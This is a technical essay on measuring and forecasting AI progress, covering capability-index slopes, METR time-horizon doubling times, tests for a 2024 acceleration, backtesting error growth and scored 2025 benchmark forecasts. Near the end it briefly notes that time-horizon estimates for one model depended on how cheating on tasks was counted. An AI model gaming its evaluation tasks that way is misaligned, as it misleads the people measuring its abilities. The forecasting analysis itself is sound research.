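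The scale is anchored to the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so the pace between their releases is 17.7 points a year by definition. A rate for any other period is therefore a comparison with that pace. Progress from March 2023 to June 2024 was about a sixth as fast, and progress in the ten months after GPT-5's release was about five-sixths as fast.

The estimated slope also depends on the starting date. Epoch's earlier edition went back to December 2021, when DeepMind's Gopher scored 104. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, a gain of about 17 points a year. This rate is very uncertain because Gopher's interval runs from 82 to 110. But progress may have been fast, slowed for a year or so after GPT-4, and then recovered. A forecaster whose data began in 2023 would see only the recovery and might think the faster pace was new.

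### Doubling times

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the 50% time horizon has doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023 and about every 89 days since 2024. On the older task suite, the first two figures were 195.8 and 165.3 days. The doubling time since 2019 is therefore almost the same on both suites, while the doubling time since 2023 is about a fifth shorter on the new one.

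These windows are nested, so the models of 2024 and 2025 count in all three. Comparing nested windows understates a change of pace, because the recent models also shift the long-run estimate toward the recent one. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 240 days for four years and then every 120 days for two. Each period contains about six doublings, so the six years average one doubling every 180 days. Comparing the last two years with the full record would make progress look 1.5 times as fast, when the pace had actually doubled.

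Separate windows avoid this. METR's January 2026 values put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time between two models is

doubling time = days between releases / log₂(later time horizon / earlier time horizon)

There were 4.1 doublings in the 713 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or one every 174 days. There were 2.4 in the 273 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, or one every 113 days. Values from the older suite, which Epoch AI reproduces, give doubling times of 210 and 115 days for the same two periods, so the speed-up didn't come from the new tasks.

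The 89-day figure is shorter than either. It comes from a line fitted to every record since the start of 2024, and a window that starts just before a jump includes the whole jump in its slope. On the older suite, the doubling time up to Opus 4.5 is 115 days if the window starts at Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and 132 days if it starts at Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. Claude 3 Opus didn't set a record on METR's measure, so counting only record-setting models would have excluded the 115-day estimate.

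Short windows are as unreliable here as on the ECI. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the time horizon on the older suite grew at a rate that would double it every 440 days. Over the next five days, until Opus 4.5 came out, the rate was one doubling every six days.

### How much error the doubling times carry

METR's 95% intervals leave a lot of room around the 113 days. Pairing the lowest plausible value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the highest for Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of about 60 days, and the reverse pairing gives about 400. That range is too wide. It requires both estimates to be at opposite extremes at once, which would be unlikely even if their errors were independent, and they aren't independent because both models attempted the same tasks. If METR's human times are too long, for example, both time horizons are too long, and the error largely cancels from their ratio. In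 doublings, the error in the gap between two models is

σ_gap = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. If the errors are equally large, the range of 60 to 400 days shrinks to about 70 to 260 with no correlation and to about 80 to 190 with a correlation of 0.5. The true correlation is unknown, but a moderate one seems likely. Even the narrowest of these ranges includes the earlier window's 174 days, so this pair of models can't establish a speed-up by itself.

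The two windows also share Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so an error in its time horizon moves their doubling times in opposite directions. If its true time horizon were 45 minutes, the doubling times would be about 194 and 96 days, a twofold speed-up. If it were 80 minutes, they would be about 158 and 137 days, hardly a change. Fitting a line to several models in each window makes the result depend less on any one model.

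Some errors affect all models but by different amounts, so they don't cancel out when models are compared. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes a mistake in regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. Correcting it cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. The effect would be uneven if the penalty had made the success curves too flat. A strong model passes most of the suite, so its 50% point lies near or beyond the longest tasks, and a flatter curve would reach 50% at an even longer task length.

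The correction mainly lowered recent models' time horizons, so it also lengthened recent doubling times. Opus 4.5's corrected time horizon is 293 minutes. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed at 60 minutes, the doubling time between the two models rises from 113 to 119 days. A full 20% cut to Opus 4.5's horizon would have raised it to 130 days. The correction therefore removed some of the apparent acceleration but left most of it.

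One of the main researchers behind the time-horizon measure wrote in January that many people overstate its precision, and estimated that time horizons had grown about sixfold over nine months, doubling every 106 days (METR, 2026).

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* takes the criticism further, arguing that the intervals are too wide to show a trend except over several years. Its example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was obviously better than GPT-4 even though their intervals overlap. But two models can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap. On the older suite, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's time horizon was 3.5 times GPT-4's, with a 95% range of about 1.4 to 9 times if their errors are treated as independent. The whole range is above 1, so the measure did separate these two models, which were released 15 months apart. The criticism is much stronger for models released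 within a few months of each other.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI tested whether the ECI's slope had changed, using 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted one straight line to the scores, then two straight segments that meet at a bend. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after.

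A bent line has two extra parameters, so Epoch compared the fits with two standard criteria that penalise them:

AIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln n

Here n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of squared errors, and k is the number of parameters. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. The straight line scored 48.8 on AIC and 50.4 on BIC, and the bent line scored 43.6 and 47.0. Epoch converts these differences into odds of 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1 in favour of the bend.

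The evidence for a bend is moderately good. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line fit better than the straight one about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. The 90% range was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. These results probably overstate the evidence, because both criteria count the bend's date as one ordinary parameter, although searching thousands of dates makes a convincing bend more likely to appear by chance.

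Ho and colleagues generated artificial benchmark scores with and without a sudden acceleration, fitted a line with one bend, and counted a detection whenever the second slope was at least a set multiple of the first. With moderate noise, the method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none, and in up to 54% under some conditions. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only 1/0.38, or 2.6. On the real data, the slope rose 1.95-fold in April 2024, just under the twofold threshold.

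Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) extended the test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to early data for each measure and compared their predictions for the following six months. It repeated the comparison under several rules for which models to include. Under one rule, it interpolated between records so that more frequent releases wouldn't be mistaken for faster progress.

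Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration under every rule. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. This description relies partly on hindsight, since a forecaster in early 2024 didn't know that reasoning models would become a separate category.

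A jump in September 2024 may also explain why the fitted bend falls in April, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. A bent line can't jump, so it has to steepen early to reach the later scores. In Epoch AI's later analysis, the line for reasoning models starts about 4.7 points above the line for other models and rises by 14 points a year instead of 6. If the steeper line were extended backwards, the two would meet in February 2024.

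A misdated score may have contributed. Epoch's earlier edition listed Gemini 1.5 Pro once, with a record score of 132.3 in May 2024. The later edition lists the May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. If the original score mostly reflected the September version, the earlier series showed the rise about four months too early.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line fitting best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent training at such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. The first WeirdML forecast it scored started in January 2025, after the supposed break, so the comparison had little chance of detecting a break.

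*WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the same family of tests into task lengths and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8). Its values give separate windows:

| Models | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2023 to June 2024 | 5.3 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview | June to September 2024 | 1.8 months |
| o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.6 | September 2024 to February 2026 | 6.5 months |

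Here the first reasoning model brought a jump, and the pace afterwards was no faster than before. The first row is rough, since GPT-4's interval runs from 4 to 51 minutes. The distinction still matters a lot for forecasts, because a jump adds a fixed amount, while a lasting increase in slope keeps adding more.

According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's data show growth of about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but the faster pace will probably end in 2026 or 2027. The paper argues that developers have been rapidly increasing reinforcement learning from a small base, and can't keep up that pace once it takes up a large share of their compute. The ECI records showed no such slowdown by June 2026.

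### Faster models or steeper tests

Another possible explanation is that much of the acceleration comes from the tests. Benchmarks released since 2024 tend to test what reasoning models are good at, and in Epoch's fit they are about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. The index may not fully correct for this difference in steepness, because Epoch's fitting penalty pulls the slopes towards one another. Without the penalty, the newer benchmarks are about twice as steep as the older ones.

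If newer tests are twice as steep as older ones but the fit treats them as 1.5 times as steep, it would overstate the capability gain behind each rise in their scores by a third. That would make steady progress look like a 1.33-fold acceleration. Epoch measured a 1.85-fold acceleration, so an error of this size could explain a substantial part of it but not all.

METR's suite has a similar break at about one minute, where it switches from SWAA's single actions to HCAST's longer tasks. A small improvement in reliability per step has a large effect on a task with many steps. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the chance of completing ten steps from 35% to 60%. On a logit scale, the gain over ten steps is 1.4 times the gain on one step, and over thirty steps 2.4 times. As models moved from SWAA tasks to HCAST tasks, the same improvement in reliability per step could therefore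 have produced faster growth in the time horizon. METR's measure and the ECI might then share a distortion, and their agreement about 2024 would be weaker confirmation than it seems.

The timing of the change in task type only loosely matches that of the supposed acceleration. GPT-4's time horizon was already past one minute in March 2023, a year before the acceleration supposedly began. SWAA results still helped shape GPT-4's fitted curve, so their effect may have faded gradually over the next models. But the doubling time kept falling well after the change in task type. On the older suite, it was about 258 days from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 157 from there to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 115 from there to Opus 4.5. A single change in task type doesn't easily explain the last drop, although the errors on each figure are large.

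The measurement explanation predicts no acceleration on WeirdML, because the benchmark uses one test throughout, with a fairly gentle slope. Epoch's explanation, that developers didn't train for WeirdML's restrictive conditions, predicts the same, so WeirdML can't distinguish between the two explanations. Epoch's mathematics index accelerated, but only one of its main components, MATH Level 5, dates from before 2024, and that test's slope is 30% to 40% less steep than the others.

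If reasoning models caused the acceleration, models without reasoning should have continued at their old pace. Epoch's single line for non-reasoning models rises by 6 points a year, but the record scores among those models rose by only 3.0 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 11 a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Steeper tests would produce this pattern, since both kinds of model were scored on the newer tests. Better data and training methods would too, if developers applied them to every model. Either way, reasoning models don't seem to account for the whole change.

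Several experiments could separate the explanations:

- **Keep the test fixed.** Evaluators could run models from 2023 to 2026 on one set of tasks that all of them partly solve. An acceleration there couldn't come from replacing old tests with steeper ones.
- **Refit the index on matched benchmarks.** An analyst could keep only benchmarks of similar steepness, or balance the subjects across the whole period. If the bend disappeared, the tests would be the likely cause.
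- **Break the link between task type and length.** METR could write multi-step tasks that take people under a minute and simpler, repetitive tasks that take an hour. It could then check whether the pace changes with length or with type.

The fixed test is the most direct but the hardest to build. Any question that GPT-4 sometimes answered correctly in 2023 is likely to be easy for the best models of 2026, so the test needs a wide range of difficulty and many questions at each level.

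### Telling a bend from a curve

Evidence against one slope doesn't determine what should replace it. For time horizons, the three main candidates are

exponential: ln h = a + bt

piecewise exponential: ln h = a + bt + c × max(0, t − t₀)

faster than exponential: ln h = a + bt + ct²

where h is the time horizon, t is time, and c is positive. Under the first, the doubling time never changes. Under the second, it changes once, at t₀. Under the third, every doubling is quicker than the last. A hyperbola, ln h = a + b/(t₀ − t), is more extreme still, since the time horizon becomes infinite at the date t₀. The same shapes apply to the ECI, with the score in place of ln h.

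Kwa and colleagues preferred a plain exponential to a hyperbola, but their data ended in March 2025, before most of the fast growth. With another year of results, Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves predicted about equally well on each measure, and concluded that it couldn't determine a growth rate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the same claim about time horizons. A commenter added that METR's public data has only one human time per task, which isn't enough to learn much from. As a result, the 80% time horizons depend largely on the modeller's prior assumptions.

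A rough calculation shows how many models would be enough. Suppose models come out at regular intervals and scatter around the true trend by a typical amount s, and that the two best-fitting curves differ by a typical amount d over the period. For an 80% chance of telling the curves apart at the usual 5% significance level,

n ≈ 7.9 × (s/d)²

If the trend bends in the middle of the period, the gap between the bent line and the best straight line is d = 0.072 × Δ × T, where Δ is the change in slope and T is the length of the period. The gap between the bent line and the best smooth curve of the form a + bt + ct² is a quarter as large. Since n is inversely proportional to the square of d, telling a bend from a smooth curve takes sixteen times as many models as telling it from a straight line.

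| Series | Change in slope | Scatter | Models to tell a bend from a straight line | Models to tell a bend from a smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, December 2021 to December 2025 | 7 points a year | 3 points | 17 | 280 |
| ECI over four years, with the scatter of recent records | 7 points a year | 1.2 points | 6 | 45 |
| Time horizon, March 2023 to November 2025 | 1.1 doublings a year | 0.4 doublings | 26 | 410 |

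The scatter in the first row comes from Epoch's fit statistics, and the scatter in the second is the typical distance of reasoning models from their trend line. For the second row, the formula gives only three models for a straight line, but a bent line has four parameters, so six is a practical minimum. The time-horizon row is based on the 174-day and 113-day windows and an assumed error about as large as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. All the figures apply only if the analyst knows the date of the bend in advance, and searching for it raises the number needed.

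Epoch's 17 records were therefore about enough to reject a straight line if the acceleration was real, but far too few to show whether it happened once or is still going on. With slopes like those Epoch found, a smooth curve would be rising at about 18 points a year by the end of the four years, and that rate would increase by another 3 each year. A bent line would keep rising at 15 points a year. The two forecasts differ more the further ahead they go, even though both fit the data almost equally well.

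Waiting for more releases would take a long time. Reasoning models set 13 ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026, or about 7.5 a year, but reaching 45 in four years would require about 11 a year. Adding every minor release would help less than adding the same number of independent models, because models from one developer often share a base model and its errors. Reducing the scatter would be more effective. If evaluators halved it by running more tasks at the relevant difficulty, they would need only a quarter as many models.

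## Backtesting at several distances

Two curves that fit the past equally well can differ in how well they forecast. In a backtest, the analyst measures this by picking a past date, fitting each method only to earlier data, forecasting what came later and recording the errors.

In an expanding-window backtest, the analyst repeats the fit and forecast from successive cutoffs, each time using all the data up to the cutoff. Suppose there are yearly scores from 2019 to 2026 and each fit needs at least three. The first fit covers 2019 to 2021 and forecasts the next five years, the second covers 2019 to 2022 and forecasts the next four, and so on, for a total of fifteen forecasts. Five of these are for one year ahead, but only one is for five years ahead. A rolling window works the same way but drops the oldest data so that every fit covers the same number of years.

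A single average over the fifteen errors would mostly reflect the short forecasts. If the typical error is 3 points at one year and grows by 3 points with each further year, the average is 7 points, less than half the 15-point error at five years. The analyst therefore has to report the errors separately for each distance.

The fifteen forecasts also aren't independent tests. If a new kind of model lifts every score from 2024 onwards by 10 points, the jump falls between the cutoff and the target year in nine of the forecasts, so missing this one event looks like nine separate failures.

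### Leakage

A backtest overstates a method's accuracy when the forecast uses information from after the cutoff. Fitting a curve to later scores does this directly, but the analyst's choice of benchmark or curve can do it too. Someone who backtests forecasts on SWE-bench Verified today has picked a benchmark that became well known partly because models improved on it so quickly. Benchmarks on which models stalled attract less attention, so this choice favours methods that predict fast progress. Choosing the curve after seeing the outcome also inflates the method's measured accuracy. For example, a line that bends in 2024 does very well in a backtest from 2023, even though nobody in 2023 had a reason to draw the bend.

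Indices also leak later information into a backtest, but less visibly. Epoch AI estimates all ECI scores together, so the current score of a 2023 model depends partly on benchmarks and models that came later. To avoid this, a backtest would use the edition of the index that existed at each cutoff. METR first published its time-horizon measure in March 2025, so no edition exists for earlier cutoffs.

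The safest remedy is to choose the benchmark, the curve and the rule for including models before looking at any outcomes. A dated, published forecast meets this condition automatically.

### How fast errors normally grow

Even a sound method makes larger errors at longer distances, so the analyst needs to know how much growth to expect. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out from yearly cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and milk. They treated each record as a random walk with drift:

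y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so shocks accumulate. In an ordinary regression model, costs return to the trend line after every shock.

The forecast takes the latest value and adds the average yearly change over the last m years, multiplied by the distance τ. Its error has two sources. The shocks still to come add a variance of K² for every year ahead, or K²τ in total. The estimated slope is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and that mistake repeats every year, which adds K²τ²/m. Together,

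error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

When the analyst has to estimate K from the same m years, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 when m is 5, and it is the same at every distance, so it doesn't change how errors grow. With m = 5, the bracket equals 1.2 at one year and 10 at five years, so the typical five-year error is √(10/1.2), or about 2.9, times the one-year error. The typical error is 5 times the one-year error at ten years and about 9 times at twenty years.

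Beyond m years, the slope term is the larger of the two. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, time horizons start at o1's 39 minutes, double every 218 days, and reach one month in 4.8 years. If the true doubling time were twice as long, the milestone would come 4.8 years later, whereas if o1's true time horizon were half as long, it would come only 0.6 years later.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting each technology's cost from every possible past year with m = 5, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with distance roughly as predicted, but the mean squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied. The likely reason is that shocks in neighbouring years tend to have the same sign. Writing each year's shock as v_t + θv_{t−1}, where the v are independent with variance σ², changes the error variance to

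σ²[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

A θ of 0.63 matched the observed errors well, and it makes the five-year error about 3.7 times the one-year error. But that value was chosen to match those errors, while direct estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25. The larger value may be compensating for other faults in the model.

Their solar panel forecast applies the formula to 33 years of data, with K at 0.15 and prices falling by about 10% a year. The central forecast for 2030 is 18% of the 2013 price. The standard error of the log price is about 1.03, so one standard error in either direction multiplies or divides the forecast price by 2.8. The forecast implies about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

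Farmer and Lafond's selection of technologies is a mild form of leakage. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the middle of the record could not have known which trends would last, so testing only the remaining 53 probably makes extrapolation look somewhat safer than it was.

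Faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks. On average, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. If a time horizon doubles every 207 days, its natural logarithm grows by 1.22 a year, which would imply a K of about 0.95. With six years of data, the basic formula then gives an 80% interval more than five years wide for a milestone a little over four years away. Kwa and colleagues' 80% interval for a one-month time horizon was about two years wide, and they warned that it didn't account for future changes in the trend. The wider interval is only a rough guide, because it applies a relation found in technology costs to time horizons, which are growing faster than any technology in the sample improved. The fastest of those, DNA sequencing, improved at 0.84 a year.

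### When errors outgrow the curve

How errors grow with distance can show that a trend doesn't hold. The table gives the ratio of the five-year error to the one-year error for the same forecasting rule, with m = 5, when only one thing disturbs the trend.

| What disturbs the trend | Five-year error ÷ one-year error |
|---|---|
| Measurement error around a fixed line | 1.6 |
| Independent shocks that accumulate | 2.9 |
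| Accumulating shocks with θ = 0.63 | 3.7 |
| One lasting change of slope, on the forecast date | 5 |
| A slope that changes by the same amount every year | 8.3 |

Ratios well above 3 or 4 suggest that the slope is changing. If the slope changes once, the error is the change in slope times the distance, so it grows fivefold when the distance does. If the slope keeps changing, the forecast starts from an outdated slope and falls further behind every year.

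A low ratio is weaker evidence that a trend is sound. AI scores contain a lot of measurement error, which inflates the one-year errors and can hide a drifting slope. Percentage scores also have a ceiling, which limits how far a forecast can miss as scores approach it, so analysts should measure the errors in logits, ECI points or doublings of the time horizon.

Changing m also tests whether the slope is stable, because older data improve the forecast if it is and worsen the forecast if the slope drifts. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors fell steadily as they raised m from 4 to 16, which is good evidence that most of those technologies had fairly stable slopes.

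### Six ways to forecast a benchmark

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, ran an expanding-window backtest on 38 language models with scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They then tested each forecasting method on three splits, fitting it to the first group to forecast the second, to the first two to forecast the third, and to the first three to forecast the fourth.

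The six methods combine two possible inputs with three ways to predict a benchmark score. The input is either a model's release date or its training compute, adjusted for how developers split that compute between model size and data. The first way is to predict the score directly from the input with an S-curve. The other two first predict a general measure of capability with a straight line, then convert it into a score with an S-curve. One uses the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The other uses PC-1, the weighted mix of benchmark scores that accounts for most of the variation between models. To prevent leakage, Pimpale and colleagues left the target benchmark out of PC-1 and calculated PC-1 only from data available at each cutoff.

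They first tested only the last step, using an S-curve to predict a model's benchmark scores from its actual PC-1, Elo rating, compute or release date. The typical errors (root mean square) were 0.068 for PC-1, 0.080 for Elo, 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for release date, where 0.1 is ten percentage points.

They then tested the full methods, but only on record-setting models:

| Route | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
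|---|---|---|
| Straight to the benchmark | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Compute describes a model better than its release date does, yet the two best full methods start from the date. Much of this discrepancy arises because the samples differ. Companies release small and large models in the same month, so compute can distinguish models that share a release date. This advantage largely disappears among record-setting models. The date also reflects improvements in algorithms and data, which compute leaves out.

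The ranking is uncertain because few models set records, and a split with no record-setting models dropped out of the average. The jump from 0.095 to 0.197 on the Elo route suggests that a handful of models can change these figures a lot. The method with the lowest of the six noisy errors also probably owes part of its lead to luck. Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best method, from date through Elo, for their own forecasts because nearly all leading models have public Elo ratings.

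The distances were also short. Pimpale and colleagues note that some test windows covered only two months and that they have little evidence about longer periods. They averaged the errors over splits instead of separating them by distance. As a rough estimate from the random-walk formula, if a forecast based on two years of data had an error of 8 points at two months, its error at one year would be about 24 points.

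Agreement between a date-based and a compute-based forecast would add little assurance that either is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared cost forecasts based on calendar time with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods' errors had the same sign and a similar size. Training compute has also grown steadily with time, so whatever makes one kind of AI forecast wrong will probably make the other wrong too.

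### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Pimpale and colleagues also published forecasts for January 2026 on three benchmarks for AI agents. For SWE-bench Verified, they forecast 54% with a simple agent and 87% with the best available software around the model. Around the same time, Sage ran an online survey asking people to forecast five benchmarks for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the survey's median forecasts and the outcomes.

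| Benchmark | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | none | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | none | 40.7% |

The table compares forecasts with the best published results, so for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench it shows the forecasts for the best available agent software. The 54% forecast is for a much weaker set-up, limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens with no special prompts. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this simple agent had scored about 33%, while the best public agent scored 62.2%. Testing the 54% forecast would require running late-2025 models in the simple agent. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues made only one forecast,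 using scores that METR had collected without trying hard to get the best out of each model.

Pimpale and colleagues' SWE-bench forecast was 6 points too high and their Cybench forecast 16 points too low, both smaller errors than the rough calculation's 24 points. Faulty problems in SWE-bench may put scores much above 84% out of reach, which may explain part of the error there. The low forecasts are consistent with a limitation the researchers stated in advance. They had fitted their curves almost entirely to models from before long reasoning became widespread, and warned that progress might be faster.

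The central forecast for RE-Bench was a score of 1, the level of human experts, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The score passed 1 before the end of 2025, about a year earlier than the central date but inside the interval. Because the interval spans nearly eight years, this success is only weak evidence that the method works.

At a distance of about a year, the survey's forecasts missed by an average of 10 points on the four benchmarks with percentage scores. A forecast of no change from the scores at the start of the survey would have missed by 40 points. That comparison is a little generous to the survey, because OpenAI announced o3 while it was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports 413 participants, of whom 275 answered after the announcement. A forecast of no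 change from the scores after o3 would still have missed by 30 points.

On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the survey and the trend-based method missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so averaging them would hardly have helped. Even strong forecasters overestimated SWE-bench Verified. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project came tenth overall, but SWE-bench was his worst question relative to other forecasters.

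A shorter-range forecast was less accurate on that benchmark. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, expected the score to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year. The best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The scenario therefore missed by 10.5 points at a distance of a few months, compared with the survey's 7 points at a year. Two forecasts are too few to overturn the usual pattern of error growing with distance, so an analyst needs many forecasts at each distance before drawing the curve.

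An expert panel's forecast missed by much more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast that the best accuracy on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025 soon after the survey closed, years earlier than the panel expected. LiveCodeBench Pro's problems change over time, so later scores may be lower, but the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more.

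In the institute's earlier work, both subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, also underestimated progress on MMLU and two other benchmarks. Participants in the Sage survey had no consistent bias. Their forecasts were too high on one benchmark, close on two and too low on two. The groups answered different questions at different times, so these results don't show which kind of forecaster is better.

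People who forecast a proxy fairly accurately didn't always forecast the wider outcome as well. A forecaster at the newsletter Planned Obsolescence answered the Sage survey in December 2024 and later scored those answers. The benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high, while the forecast of AI companies' revenue was much too low.

### Time horizons, backwards and forwards

METR's time-horizon trend has had an unusual backtest, which went from newer models to older ones. Kwa and colleagues first measured only models from 2023 and 2024, on tasks longer than a minute. The doubling time was about six months, or about three months without the two models from 2023. To estimate the trend more reliably, they wrote the very short SWAA tasks, which even GPT-2 could sometimes do, and extended the series back to 2019. The doubling time over the whole period was 207 days, compared with 172 days for 2023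 to 2025 without the short tasks. They judged the difference to be within the margin of error.

The check could have failed, and it covered a reasonably long period. Over the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the two doubling times imply growth that differs by a factor of 2.8, while the time horizon grew more than a hundredfold. The check was still easier to pass than a real forecast, because the long series includes the recent models, which makes the two slopes more similar. And a check on the past can only show that growth had been fairly steady until then.

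The latest model Kwa and colleagues measured was o3, released in April 2025, with a time horizon of about 110 minutes. As a forward test, the table extends each of their three trends from that point to two later models and compares the results with METR's corrected measurements.

| Basis of the forecast | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 207 days (2019–2025) | 230 min | 295 min |
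| Doubling every 172 days (2023–2025) | 270 min | 360 min |
| Doubling every three months (2024 only) | 610 min | 1,070 min |
| Measured | 293 min | 719 min |

At seven months, the two slower trends were close and the fastest was too high by a factor of two. At ten months, the 207-day trend was too low by a factor of 2.4, and the three-month trend was too high by a factor of 1.5. The change of task suite doesn't explain the good match in November, because Opus 4.5 had almost the same time horizon on both versions. Opus 4.6 has a value only on the newer suite, which may have raised its measured time horizon.

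If growth had been constant, the trend fitted to the most data should have done best. It did worst in February, which is consistent with a change in slope. Two models from one company are weak evidence of such a change, and both measurements have wide intervals. Kwa and colleagues had good reason at the time to distrust the three-month figure, which was based on very few models.

Forecasts of the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 will be harder to score. METR has since changed its tasks, and its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. A forecast's score could therefore depend on which task suite and scoring rule it specified, if any.

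### Why long tests are so rare

None of the AI benchmark forecasts scored here looked much more than a year ahead. Few longer forecasts can be tested yet because a forecast τ years ahead, based on a fit to m yearly changes, needs m + τ + 1 yearly values. With m = 5, the eight yearly values of the time horizon from 2019 to 2026 allow two forecasts one year ahead and one forecast two years ahead. The first five-year test will be possible in 2029.

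Epoch AI's test of benchmark predictions spanned a tenfold increase in training compute, which takes about 1.6 years at the recent rate of growth. But the test held out the models with the most compute, regardless of release date, so it can't show whether the relation between compute and benchmark scores also holds for models trained years later with different methods.

Farmer and Lafond compensated for short records by pooling data from many technologies. Pooling AI benchmarks would help less, because their scores come from the same models. In earlier work that Pimpale and colleagues cite, a single common factor explained about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. A new kind of model would change scores on most benchmarks at once, so thirty benchmarks might provide little more evidence about a change in slope than a few.

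Many longer-range AI forecasts exist, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted twelve major surveys between 2006 and 2020. But past forecasts were mostly about machine intelligence in general, which has no yearly measure, so they can't be used to plot forecast error at one, two and five years.

For now, the error margin of a five-year or ten-year AI forecast has to come largely from other technologies, where long-range evidence is also limited. Only nine of Farmer and Lafond's 53 series are long enough for even one twenty-year test with m = 5. Those nine provide 121 forecasts at that distance, 54 of them for the price of milk in the United States.

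## Checking the proxy against results in the world

A backtest measures how well a method forecasts the proxy. A method can pass a backtest even if f, the rule that converts the proxy into the target, is badly wrong. Checking f requires data on the target itself, which arrive slowly.

Medicine has long had the same problem. A trial may need years to show whether a drug prolongs life, so researchers often measure something quicker, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour, which they call a surrogate endpoint. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when this is safe. A test for an effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, gives his main condition in terms of how fast patients reach the outcome. For a simple yes-or-no outcome it becomes

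P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

where Y is the outcome, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment. In plain words, once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve the prediction of the outcome. The surrogate must also predict the outcome in the first place.

For AI, the "treatment" is whatever produced the model, such as its training method or its year of release. Prentice's condition then requires two models with the same score to be equally useful, even if one came out in 2023 and the other in 2026. This is the requirement that f stay the same over time.

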